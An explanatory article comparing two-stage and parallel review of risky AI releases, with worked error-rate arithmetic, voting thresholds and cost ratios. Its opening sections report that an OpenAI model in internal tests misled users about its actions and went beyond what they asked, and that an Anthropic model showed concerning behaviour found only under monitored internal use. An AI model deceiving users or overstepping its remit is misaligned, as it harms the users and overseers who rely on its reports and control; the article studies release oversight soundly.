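# Two-stage and parallel review of risky releases when reviewer time is limited

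## The release decision and the two ways to get it wrong

Release review is the check an organisation makes before it puts a new and possibly dangerous system into use. To avoid relying on one person's decision, the organisation can add a second reviewer in two main ways. In two-stage review, the second reviewer checks what the first has approved. In parallel review, both judge the system without seeing each other's verdicts. Which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes of each kind depends on how the organisation combines the verdicts, how much time the reviewers have and how often they err on the same cases.

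Suppose an AI developer has finished a model and plans to launch it next week. Two people have a few days to review the test results and decide whether to release it. A few days is realistic. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can run. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, also warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to tell whether such results hold outside the settings tested.

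OpenAI faced a decision like this in September 2026. It had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model misled users about its actions and went beyond what they had asked for, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI stopped the launch on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement carried by NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want, so stopping the launch kept that improvement from them.

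### Verdicts and errors

A release means making a system available, which for an AI model includes use inside the company as well as by outside users. Internal use counts because a model that acts on the company's own computers can do damage there. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a mandatory wait, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before any internal use other than safety testing.

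A hold is a decision not to release yet, whether the organisation refuses, delays or demands changes. NPR described the GPT-6.1 decision as a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) treated it as a cancellation, but it was a hold under either description. Some holds are short. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI scheduled its GPT-5.6 series for July 2026 only weeks after postponing it over the US government's cybersecurity concerns. If a developer repairs a held model and resubmits it, the repaired version counts as a new case.

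We treat every submitted release as either acceptable or unsafe. A release is unsafe if the organisation would not have let it out had it known all the facts. Danger comes in degrees, but this simplification leaves only four possible outcomes.

| | The release is acceptable | The release is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer approves | correct approval | false approval |
| Reviewer holds | false hold | correct hold |

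The false-approval rate, *a*, is the share of unsafe releases that a reviewer approves. The false-hold rate, *h*, is the share of acceptable releases that a reviewer holds. A reviewer with *a* = 0.20 approves one in five unsafe releases. The share of the reviewer's approved releases that are unsafe is easy to confuse with *a*, but it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of submitted releases that are unsafe.

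False approvals are easier to discover than false holds, because people can observe what an approved system does. In February 2026 Anthropic, another AI developer, ran a 24-hour check on an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use. The check found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (goals at odds with what the developer intended), and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic later wrote that the check had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only as staff used the model under monitoring. Whether that makes the approval a false one depends on how much misbehaviour the company would tolerate in internal use.

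Holding a model produces much less evidence about whether the decision was right than releasing it does. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported the GPT-6.1 hold in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but added that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much harm the hold prevented, and an organisation that learns only from incidents will undercount its false holds.

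### A hundred releases and one reviewer

The running example has 100 submitted releases, 5 unsafe and 95 acceptable, so the base rate is 5%. The ordinary reviewer has *a* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.10. The senior reviewer is more accurate on both counts, with *a* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.05. These round numbers are meant to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of any company's record.

For every 100 releases, an ordinary reviewer working alone approves an average of 0.20 × 5 = 1 unsafe release and holds the other 4. The same reviewer holds 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 acceptable releases and approves 85.5. About 1.2% of the 86.5 approved releases are therefore unsafe, while about 70% of the 13.5 held releases are acceptable. The second figure is high mostly because acceptable releases outnumber unsafe ones 19 to 1. At that base rate, even a modest *h* produces more false holds than correct ones.

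A senior reviewer working alone would, on average, approve 0.25 unsafe releases and hold 4.75 acceptable ones. The choice of review structure matters because senior reviewers have limited time. If their time were unlimited, they could review every release and the organisation would not need ordinary reviewers.

Whether 1 false approval and 9.5 false holds is a good result depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false holds that are as bad as one false approval. This ratio differs a lot between releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). A mistake that nobody can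 undo raises the cost ratio. Holds can also do harm. When OpenAI restricted access to new models in June 2026, it complained in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that this kept its best tools from people including those who defend computer systems. If a model is good at finding security flaws, keeping it from them is a real loss, which lowers the cost ratio.

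The best policy in the running example depends on the cost ratio, *c*, which the example leaves open. Measured in false holds per hundred releases, the ordinary reviewer's mistakes cost *c* + 9.5, approving everything without review costs 5*c*, and holding everything costs 95. The reviewer therefore does better than approving everything when *c* is above about 2.4, and better than holding everything when *c* is below 85.5. At *c* = 19, approving everything and holding everything both cost 95, while the reviewer's mistakes cost 28.5. Above 85.5, an organisation with only this reviewer should hold every release, which is a fairly strong reason to add a second reviewer.

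### Adding a second reviewer

In two-stage review, the first reviewer judges every release and the second judges only those the first sends on. Unless stated otherwise, those are the releases the first reviewer approved. The first reviewer's hold is then final, and a release goes out only if both reviewers approve it. An organisation could instead send on the held releases, which would give the developer something like an appeal.

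In parallel review, both people judge every release, so the organisation needs a rule for combining two verdicts into one decision. Under the either-can-block rule, both reviewers must approve a release. Under the either-can-approve rule, one approval is enough. Larger panels can also set a threshold between these two, such as a majority.

Requiring one approval and requiring two lead to different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) observed in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. If releases with one approval and one hold are on average worth letting out, the organisation should require only one approval; otherwise, it should require both. Which rule is better depends on the reviewers' error rates, the base rate and the cost ratio. Two-stage review of approvals applies the more cautious rule and holds every release on which the reviewers disagree.

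The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz first set up the comparison in this form in a series of papers in the 1980s. They studied how whole economies combine the judgments of people who make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared a "hierarchy", in which a project must pass a lower bureau and then a higher one, with a "polyarchy", in which a project that one firm rejects can still go to another. With equally able decision makers, the polyarchy accepts more of the bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more of the good ones. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, later described the polyarchy as giving a project a second chance and the hierarchy as giving it a second hurdle.

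Sah and Stiglitz considered the conditions that favour polyarchy more plausible. They were judging economies, and their conclusion does not carry over to the release of dangerous systems, where one bad approval may outweigh many lost opportunities. Heimann (1993) took the framework closer to that setting. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* builds both kinds of error into a theory of reliable organisations and uses it to study the US space agency NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

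Readers who go back to these papers will need to check what "Type-I error" and "Type-II error" refer to, because the meanings depend on the starting hypothesis. A Type-I error is rejecting a starting hypothesis that is true. Sah and Stiglitz in effect start from "this project is good", so they call rejecting a good project a Type-I error and approving a bad one a Type-II error. A drug trial usually starts from "this drug does not work", so its Type-I error is concluding that a useless drug works, which is a false approval. The terms "false approval" and "false hold" mean the same thing in every field.

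The original model also assumes that reviewers share only a yes or a no. Real reviewers write memos and talk to each other, which can help or mislead the second reviewer.

### What "equal headcount" can mean

A comparison between review structures is fair only if they use similar resources, most obviously the same number of reviewers. But two reviewers can divide a hundred releases between them in quite different ways. Suppose each reviewer has 100 hours.

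They can both judge every release at once. That produces 200 verdicts at one hour each and uses all 200 hours.

The two reviewers can work in sequence. If the first is an ordinary reviewer, they hold 13.5 releases on average, so the second receives 86.5. At an hour per review, the pair spends 186.5 hours. The second reviewer can use the remaining 13.5 hours for other work or spend about 69 minutes on each release instead of 60.

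The two reviewers can also split the pile. Each takes 50 releases and spends two hours on each, so the pair again uses 200 hours but produces only 100 verdicts, and neither checks the other's work. This option is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a review structure, but the organisation gives it up when it asks two people to read the same file. Whether splitting is better depends on how much a second hour lowers one reviewer's *a* and *h*, compared with what a second person's verdict adds.

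All three have the same number of reviewers. Equal hours is a stricter condition, and sequential review doesn't meet it unless the second reviewer spends the spare time on the releases. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) builds its comparison around this difference. In its model, a hierarchy accepts exactly the same projects as a committee of the same size that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer evaluations because a project that fails at a lower level never reaches the next one. As evaluations become more expensive, the hierarchy does better relative to the committee. Neither equal headcount nor equal hours accounts for senior reviewers' time being scarcer than ordinary reviewers' time.

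When calendar time is short, parallel review can have the advantage instead. Sah and Stiglitz noted that a committee whose members judge simultaneously causes the least delay, and a hierarchy the most. The delay may matter little over a steady stream of releases, because the second reviewer can work on last week's approvals while the first reads this week's submissions. It matters a great deal for a single model with a launch date. If the two reviewers have four days, parallel review gives each of them all four. In sequence, the second cannot begin until the first has finished, so they might get two days each, and the second has to reach a verdict just as the launch date arrives.

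## Error rates when reviewers make independent mistakes

Once an organisation has picked its reviewers and a rule for combining their verdicts, it can use basic probability to calculate the error rates of the whole review process. This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that each reviewer's *a* and *h* stay fixed, regardless of the reviewer's place in the process, the time available or whether the reviewer knows that someone else will check.

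Reviewers make independent mistakes if, among unsafe releases, one reviewer's decision doesn't change the chance that the other approves, and the same holds among acceptable releases. Two competent reviewers can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because they are judging the same release. Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, an online calculator for diagnostic tests, similarly assumes that when disease is present, the second test is equally likely to detect it whether or not the first did. For two ordinary reviewers, this means that the second approves 20% of all unsafe releases and also 20% of the unsafe releases that the first approved by mistake. Real reviewers often miss the same problems, so in practice the second can approve a good deal more than 20% of the unsafe releases that the first approved.

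### When both reviewers must approve

If two people each independently have a 50% chance of approving a project, the chance that both approve it is 25%. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) uses this example to show how a group can be more cautious than its members. The same calculation applies to two-stage review, but it has to be done separately for unsafe and acceptable releases.

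In the running example, the ordinary reviewer goes first and the senior reviewer second. The ordinary reviewer approves 1 of the 5 unsafe releases per hundred. The senior reviewer approves 5% of the unsafe releases that arrive, which leaves 0.05. So one unsafe release gets out for every 2,000 submissions. Writing *a*₁ and *h*₁ for the first reviewer's error rates and *a*₂ and *h*₂ for the second's:

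false-approval rate = *a*₁ × *a*₂ = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

False holds accumulate, because either reviewer can cause one. Of the 95 acceptable releases, the ordinary reviewer holds 9.5 and passes on 85.5. The senior reviewer then holds 5% of those, or about 4.3, for a total of about 13.8:

false-hold rate = *h*₁ + (1 − *h*₁) × *h*₂ = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

The factor (1 − *h*₁) appears because the second reviewer cannot hold a release that never arrives.

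Now suppose the same two people work in parallel under the either-can-block rule. A release gets out only if both approve it. For an unsafe release, the probability of this is again *a*₁ × *a*₂. For an acceptable release, it is (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂), so the false-hold rate is 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂). This expands to *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₁*h*₂, the same as the two-stage formula. If the reviewers have equal error rates, the formulas simplify to *a*² and 1 − (1 − *h*)². Two ordinary reviewers therefore have a combined false-approval rate of 0.04 and false-hold rate of 0.19.

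The same two reviewers, with the same fixed error rates, thus make the same errors in sequence and in parallel, and only the number of reviews differs. Under parallel review, the senior reviewer checks all hundred releases. Under two-stage review, the senior reviewer checks only the 86.5 that the ordinary reviewer approved. Checking the other 13.5 could not change the outcome, since one hold is enough to stop a release.

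The order of the reviewers doesn't affect the error rates either. Swapping them leaves *a*₁ × *a*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₁*h*₂ unchanged, so the rates would still be 0.01 and 0.145 if the senior reviewer went first and the ordinary reviewer checked the approvals. The usual reason for putting the senior reviewer second is to save their time.

### When one approval is enough

Under the either-can-approve rule, the organisation stops an unsafe release only if both reviewers hold it. If the reviewers have equal error rates, the probability of this is (1 − *a*)², so the false-approval rate is 1 − (1 − *a*)². For a false hold, both reviewers must wrongly hold a safe release, so the rate is *h*². For two ordinary reviewers, the false-approval rate is 0.36 and the false-hold rate is 0.01.

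This rule can also be applied in sequence, with the second reviewer hearing appeals against the first reviewer's holds. If an ordinary reviewer goes first and a senior reviewer hears appeals, the false-hold rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The false-approval rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24, higher than the ordinary reviewer's own 0.20. Even a very good appeal reviewer adds some false approvals, because every unsafe release that the first reviewer caught can be mistakenly approved on appeal.

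Timing and the rule for combining verdicts are therefore separate choices. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests*, a reference page for radiologists, explains that a doctor can run two tests together or one after the other, and can diagnose the disease when both are positive or when either is. A positive test corresponds to a hold, because the tester has found the problem. Requiring both tests to be positive is the lenient rule for releases, since a single approval is then enough. Radiopaedia's formula for that rule multiplies the two sensitivities (the shares of diseased patients each test catches). For two ordinary reviewers, this gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of unsafe releases caught, and the remaining 0.36 agrees with the false-approval rate.

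In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz wrote the two rules in terms of *p*, the chance that one reviewer approves a given project. The project passes with probability *p*² if both reviewers must approve it, and with probability *p*(2 − *p*) if one approval is enough. The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the reviewers disagree. Csaszar and Eklund show that a group chooses as if it were more risk-averse than its members under unanimity, and more willing to take risks than they are under the one-approval rule.

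### Panels of three or more

A larger panel can require any number of approvals from one up to its full size. Suppose *n* reviewers judge a release independently, each approves it with probability *p*, and the organisation lets it out if at least *k* of them approve. The probability of release is then

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* reviewers approve. Setting *p* = *a* gives the panel's false-approval rate. Setting *p* = 1 − *h* gives the share of acceptable releases that get out, and subtracting that from 1 gives the false-hold rate. With *k* = *n* this is the either-can-block rule, and with *k* = 1 it is the either-can-approve rule.

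A majority of three is the case *n* = 3, *k* = 2. A false approval happens if exactly two reviewers wrongly approve, which can occur in three ways, or if all three do:

3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³ = 3 × 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.008 = 0.104

The false-hold rate has the same form, 3*h*²(1 − *h*) + *h*³, and is 0.028. Three ordinary reviewers deciding by majority therefore make both errors less often than one does, while two equally able reviewers cannot reduce both errors under either rule. Majority voting reduces both whenever *a* and *h* are below one half, because 3*x*² − 2*x*³ is smaller than *x* for every *x* between 0 and one half.

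When every reviewer has a veto, larger panels hold more acceptable releases. Each ordinary reviewer multiplies the false-approval rate by 0.20 but also multiplies the share of acceptable releases approved by 0.90. Seven of them would approve about one in 78,000 unsafe releases and hold 52% of the acceptable ones. Under majority rule, the same seven would have a false-approval rate of 0.033 and a false-hold rate of 0.003, both better than the senior reviewer's. That result depends heavily on independence, since it requires seven people of ordinary skill to overlook different things.

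In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested committees of AI reviewers in which any member could veto a query. They had six open language models judge 492 database queries written by the same six models, and tried every possible committee of one to six judges. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. Committees of four or five had low false-approval rates, but they also approved fewer of the correct queries. Results also varied among committees of the same size, depending on which models were included. Even the best single model was much weaker than the ordinary reviewer of the running example. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives just under 0.4 for that model and 0.70 for the ordinary reviewer.

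### The structures compared

The table applies these formulas to the running example.

| Structure | Reviewers | False-approval rate | False-hold rate | Unsafe approved per 100 releases | Acceptable held per 100 releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reviewer alone | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.50 |
| Senior reviewer alone | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Two-stage: ordinary, then senior | 2 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.05 | 13.8 |
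| Ordinary and senior in parallel, either can block | 2 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.05 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary and senior in parallel, either can approve | 2 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Two ordinary in parallel, either can block | 2 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 18.1 |
| Two ordinary in parallel, either can approve | 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.95 |
| Majority of three ordinary | 3 | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.52 | 2.66 |

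Two-stage review approves a quarter as many unsafe releases as two ordinary reviewers who can each block, and it holds about 4 fewer acceptable releases per hundred. The whole improvement comes from replacing one ordinary reviewer with a senior one. Working in sequence adds nothing, since an ordinary and a senior reviewer working in parallel, with a veto each, do exactly as well.

If the first reviewer has the ordinary rates *a* and *h*, two-stage review makes fewer errors of both kinds than two ordinary reviewers with vetoes only if the second reviewer has lower rates of both. It has fewer false approvals if *a* × *a*₂ is less than *a* × *a*, which means that *a*₂ is below *a*. It has fewer false holds if *h* + (1 − *h*)*h*₂ is less than *h* + (1 − *h*)*h*, which means that *h*₂ is below *h*.

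A senior reviewer can catch more unsafe releases but also hold more acceptable ones. Suppose the second reviewer is an expert who catches 95% of unsafe releases but is cautious and holds 20% of acceptable ones. The false-approval rate is still 0.01, but the false-hold rate rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, or 26.6 false holds per hundred releases. Per hundred releases, replacing the second ordinary reviewer with this expert prevents 0.15 false approvals and adds 8.55 false holds, so the change is worthwhile only if one false approval is at least as bad as 57 false holds.

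The majority of three has the second-lowest combined error rate in the table, after the senior reviewer alone. But it needs a third reviewer, so it doesn't belong in a comparison at equal headcount.

### When a second reviewer is worth having

No structure in the table is best on both errors, so the choice depends on the cost ratio, *c*. Measured in false holds per hundred releases, two-stage review costs 0.05*c* + 13.775 and the senior reviewer alone costs 0.25*c* + 4.75. Putting the ordinary reviewer in front of the senior one prevents 0.20 false approvals and adds 9.025 false holds. The two costs are equal at

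*c* = 9.025 / 0.20 ≈ 45

Two-stage review makes better decisions than the senior reviewer alone only when a false approval is more than about 45 times as bad as a false hold. When a false approval is 20 times as bad, the weighted error total is 14.8 for two-stage review and 9.75 for the senior reviewer alone. An organisation with that ratio might still put an ordinary reviewer first to spare the senior reviewer 13.5 reviews per hundred releases, but its decisions would be worse.

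The break-even point moves a lot with the base rate. If *b* is the share of submitted releases that are unsafe, the general formula is

*c* = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*h*₁(1 − *h*₂)] / [(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂]

For the running example's reviewers, the factor that depends on error rates is 0.095 / 0.04, or 2.375. At a base rate of 5%, the first bracket is 19, so the break-even ratio is about 45. The ratio is about 235 at a base rate of 1% and 9.5 at 20%. It is higher when unsafe submissions are rare because the extra reviewer has few of them to catch and many acceptable releases to hold by mistake.

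The organisation can reach the same answer by tracking the odds that a release is acceptable, and this method also covers every other way of combining the two verdicts. Before any review, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. An ordinary reviewer approves 90% of acceptable releases and 20% of unsafe ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. A hold multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.80, or one eighth. The senior reviewer's approval multiplies the odds by 19, and a hold divides them by 19. Because the reviewers make independent mistakes, the organisation can multiply these numbers together. Releasing is worthwhile whenever the resulting odds are higher than *c*.

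| Ordinary reviewer | Senior reviewer | Odds that the release is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| approves | approves | 19 × 4.5 × 19 ≈ 1,625 to 1 |
| holds | approves | 19 × ⅛ × 19 ≈ 45 to 1 |
| approves | holds | 19 × 4.5 ÷ 19 = 4.5 to 1 |
| holds | holds | 19 × ⅛ ÷ 19 ≈ 0.13 to 1 |

If *c* is below 4.5, approval from either reviewer is enough for release. Between 4.5 and 45, the organisation should follow the senior reviewer's recommendation, whatever the ordinary reviewer's verdict. Between 45 and about 1,625 it should require both approvals, and above that it should hold everything, because even two approvals leave too much risk. With the ordinary reviewer alone, it would have to hold everything above 85.5, so adding the senior reviewer allows some releases when *c* is between 85.5 and about 1,625.

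Engineers use the same method to combine readings from many sensors. According to *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013), when each sensor sends only a yes or a no to a central computer and their errors are independent, the best rule is a weighted sum that gives more reliable sensors more weight. The weights are logarithms of multipliers like the ones above, since adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. With two unequal reviewers, using a weighted sum often means following the better one.

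Two ordinary reviewers have equal weight, so only the number of approvals matters. When they disagree, the odds that the release is safe are 19 × 4.5 × ⅛, or about 10.7 to 1. One approval should be enough if the cost ratio is below 10.7, and the organisation should require both if it is above. Sah and Stiglitz gave a version of this condition for the case where good and bad projects are equally common and equally consequential. Requiring one approval is then better if a reviewer's chances of approving a good project and a bad one add up to less than 1, which here means *a* is below *h*. The ordinary reviewer's *a* is twice *h*, so their condition favours requiring both.

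At exactly 10.7, a second ordinary reviewer adds nothing under either rule. This follows from a more general result that Li and Hai (2026) prove for panels of equally able reviewers in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. When only one of two reviewers approves, one rule releases and the other holds, so averaged over the two rules, the pair performs exactly like one reviewer. In the table, 0.20 and 1.80 unsafe releases average to 1.00, and 18.05 and 0.95 false holds average to 9.5. The better rule therefore does at least as well as a single reviewer, and the other does no better.

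An organisation that adds a reviewer may be worse off if it picks the wrong rule. At a cost ratio of 5, errors cost 14.5 with one ordinary reviewer and 19.05 with two who each have a veto. *Dynamic screening* (2022) reports a similar result in a model with several noisy screening stages, where adding one referee or stage can make the outcome worse even though adding many would probably improve it.

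### How many approvals to require

Sah and Stiglitz worked out in 1988 how many approvals a committee of a given size should require, a number they called the level of consensus. They combined the share of bad projects and the stakes into one measure, β, which is the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones if the organisation accepted everything. In the running example, β is 5*c* / 95, or *c* / 19. At *c* = 19, β equals 1, and a project picked at random and accepted without review is worth nothing on average.

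Their condition for the best level of consensus amounts to applying the odds test one vote at a time. For three ordinary reviewers, the odds are about 1.3 to 1 after one approval and two holds, 48 to 1 after two approvals and one hold, and 1,731 to 1 after three approvals. A majority is therefore the best requirement for any cost ratio between 1.3 and 48. Above 48, all three should have to approve.

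Several of their results describe how the best level of consensus changes. The most useful for release review is that the level should rise when a larger share of projects are bad, when each bad one causes a larger loss, or when each good one brings a smaller gain. Suppose the cost ratio is 20 and the base rate of bad projects rises from 5% to 20%, perhaps because developers have started to submit a more dangerous kind of system. The starting odds that a project is good fall from 19 to 4, and the odds after two approvals and one hold fall from 48 to about 10. Because 10 is below the cost ratio, two approvals out of three are no longer enough, and the panel has to be unanimous.

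They also found that if β is above 1 and reviewers approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones, the committee should never require less than a majority. The ordinary reviewers fit this description whenever *c* is above 19. If β is below 1 and reviewers reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones, the committee should not require much more than a majority. Majority rule is best when β equals 1 and both errors are equally common. When one condition favours a higher threshold and the other a lower one, the result does not apply and the organisation has to calculate the best threshold.

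A larger committee should require more approvals, but the number required should rise by less than the number of members added. Suppose approving an unsafe release is 60 times as bad as holding a safe one, so the odds that a release is safe must be at least 60 to 1 before it is approved. With three ordinary reviewers, all three should have to approve. With five, four should have to approve, because the odds that the release is safe are only 27 to 1 after three approvals and two holds, but 974 to 1 after four approvals and one hold. Requiring four of five allows for one mistaken hold, so the false-hold rate is 0.08, compared with 0.27 when all three of three must approve. The false-approval rate is also slightly lower, at 0.007 compared with 0.008.

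Better reviewers can call for either a higher or a lower approval requirement, and Sah and Stiglitz could determine the direction only in special cases, such as when the two errors are equally common. If β is above 1 in that case, the committee should relax its requirement as the reviewers improve, because it can safely let more good projects through. A panel of three senior reviewers would need unanimity only above a cost ratio of 361. At a ratio of 60, it should approve a release with two votes, whereas a panel of three ordinary reviewers should require all three.

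Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee's error rate approaches zero as it grows, provided that the share of votes required for approval is between a reviewer's two approval rates, which for ordinary reviewers means more than 20% and less than 90%. They say the cost of evaluations keeps real organisations from reaching this limit. Mistakes that reviewers share would also keep the error rate above zero, however large the committee.

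Li and Hai tested whether choosing the threshold by cost works better than majority rule. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions, all with known correct verdicts. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, used those rates to choose a threshold for each committee and measured the losses on the other half. Their settings correspond to cost ratios between about 5 and 76 in the running example. Choosing thresholds as if the models' errors were independent cut the average loss from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50, on the researchers' scale. The errors weren't independent, and allowing for that lowered the loss a little further, to 50.77, so most of the gain came from taking costs into account.

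To do this, an organisation needs estimates of its base rate and cost ratio, and both will be rough. Li and Hai suggest working with a plausible range and checking whether the best threshold changes within it. Often it won't change. An organisation that knows only that its cost ratio is between 5 and 40 should still follow the senior reviewer in the running example, and should still use a majority with three ordinary reviewers.

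### What a yes or no leaves out

A reviewer writes "approve" whether they are almost certain that a release is safe or barely lean that way. Sah and Stiglitz accepted this limit because they thought members of an organisation could never share everything they know.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, calculated how much accuracy a group can gain from knowing how confident its members are. In their example, three people independently answer a question with two equally likely options, and each is right 70% of the time. If none of them can tell their good judgments from their bad ones, the best they can do is a majority vote, which is right 78.4% of the time. If each person instead knows the answer for certain 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, each is still right 70% of the time, since half of the guesses succeed. But if they say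 when they are certain, the group can be wrong only when all three are guessing. That happens 21.6% of the time, and the group is wrong in half of those cases, so it is right 89.2% of the time, which is the largest possible gain. If confidence varies more smoothly, as standard models of perception assume, the group is right 82% of the time.

The calculation assumes that people's confidence matches their accuracy. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, compared this kind of calculation with the decisions of real groups. Students worked in seven groups of three. Each student watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue dots, judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it, and recorded an answer and a confidence rating. The group then discussed the question and agreed on an answer. A simple majority of the individual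 answers was right 66.7% of the time. Weighting each answer by the logarithm of the odds implied by the student's confidence raised this to 76.2%, the same accuracy the groups reached through discussion. The experiment was small, and two of its four scenarios were designed so that a confident individual should outweigh an unsure majority, which makes the gap larger than it would be on typical questions. The groups also gave confident members somewhat less influence than the weighting would have.

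Two-stage review can gain in the same way. Suppose the ordinary reviewer marks each hold as firm or doubtful. Firm holds cover 40% of unsafe releases and 1% of acceptable ones, and doubtful holds cover another 40% of unsafe releases and 9% of acceptable ones. These figures are invented, but they add up to the ordinary reviewer's usual 80% of unsafe releases and 10% of acceptable ones. If the senior reviewer then approves a release, the odds that it is acceptable are about 9 to 1 after a firm hold and 81 to 1 after a doubtful one. If the ordinary reviewer records only "hold", the organisation can't tell these cases apart and has only the average odds of 45 to 1.

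At a cost ratio of 60, an organisation that can't tell doubtful holds from other holds should stop every held release, for a total cost of 16.8. If it knows which holds are doubtful, it can send those to the senior reviewer and release the ones the senior reviewer approves. Per hundred releases, this adds 0.10 false approvals and prevents 8.1 false holds, which lowers the total cost to 14.7. The organisation needs no extra reviewer, but the senior reviewer would have about 10.6 more releases to read.

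## Limited time: which cases the second reviewer sees and how long each gets

The error rates so far are for reviewers who give every release as much attention as it needs. Senior reviewers seldom have time for that. An organisation can send them fewer releases or have them spend less time on each, and either choice changes the error rates.

### How many reviews a sequence takes

Sah and Stiglitz counted the reviews in a sequence where each level sees only what the level below has approved. The first level reads every case. If each level approves a case with probability *p*, the second level reads it with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. With *n* levels, the expected number of reviews per case is

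1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ) / (1 − *p*)

With two levels, a release takes 1 + *p* reviews on average, where *p* is the chance that the first reviewer passes it. If an ordinary reviewer goes first, an acceptable release takes 1.9 reviews and an unsafe one 1.2, for a total of 186.5 per hundred releases, as before. Sequential review therefore saves less than 7% of the reviews needed when both reviewers read every release, and the senior reviewer still has to read 86.5 of every hundred. Adding a third level of ordinary reviewers would bring the total to about 264 instead of 300.

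The saving is small because most releases are acceptable and most reviewers can see that. If the first level passed only a quarter of cases, as a selective conference does with papers, two levels would need 125 reviews per hundred cases instead of 200.

Sah and Stiglitz also worked out the opposite arrangement, in which only rejected cases move on. The expected number of reviews is then [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *p*, which for two levels is 2 − *p*. An acceptable release takes an average of 1.1 reviews and an unsafe one 1.8. The expected total is 113.5 reviews, of which the senior reviewer does only 13.5. Hearing appeals therefore takes much less of the senior reviewer's time than checking approvals, but an appeal reviewer never sees the unsafe releases that the first reviewer approved.

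### Sending on the holds

Sending the first reviewer's holds to the senior reviewer, instead of the approvals, takes less than a sixth as many senior reviews. It lowers the false-hold rate from 0.145 to 0.005 but raises the false-approval rate from 0.01 to 0.24.

The organisation can improve on this by asking the first reviewer to be stricter. To see what strictness costs, suppose that a reviewer ends each review with an overall impression of how dangerous the release looks, and holds it if the impression is above some cut-off. Impressions of acceptable releases follow a bell curve. Impressions of unsafe releases follow another with the same spread and a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, *d*. The two error rates determine it:

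*d* = *z*(1 − *a*) + *z*(1 − *h*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the point, in standard deviations from the average, below which a share *x* of a bell curve lies. For the ordinary reviewer, *d* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For the senior reviewer, it is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. Moving the cut-off lowers one error rate and raises the other, but leaves *d* unchanged. An ordinary reviewer who approves only 2% of unsafe releases has to hold 47% of acceptable ones.

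That would be a terrible record for a reviewer working alone, but it suits a reviewer whose holds all go to someone better. The senior reviewer now reads about 50 releases per hundred, and the combined rates are

false-approval rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

false-hold rate = 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.024

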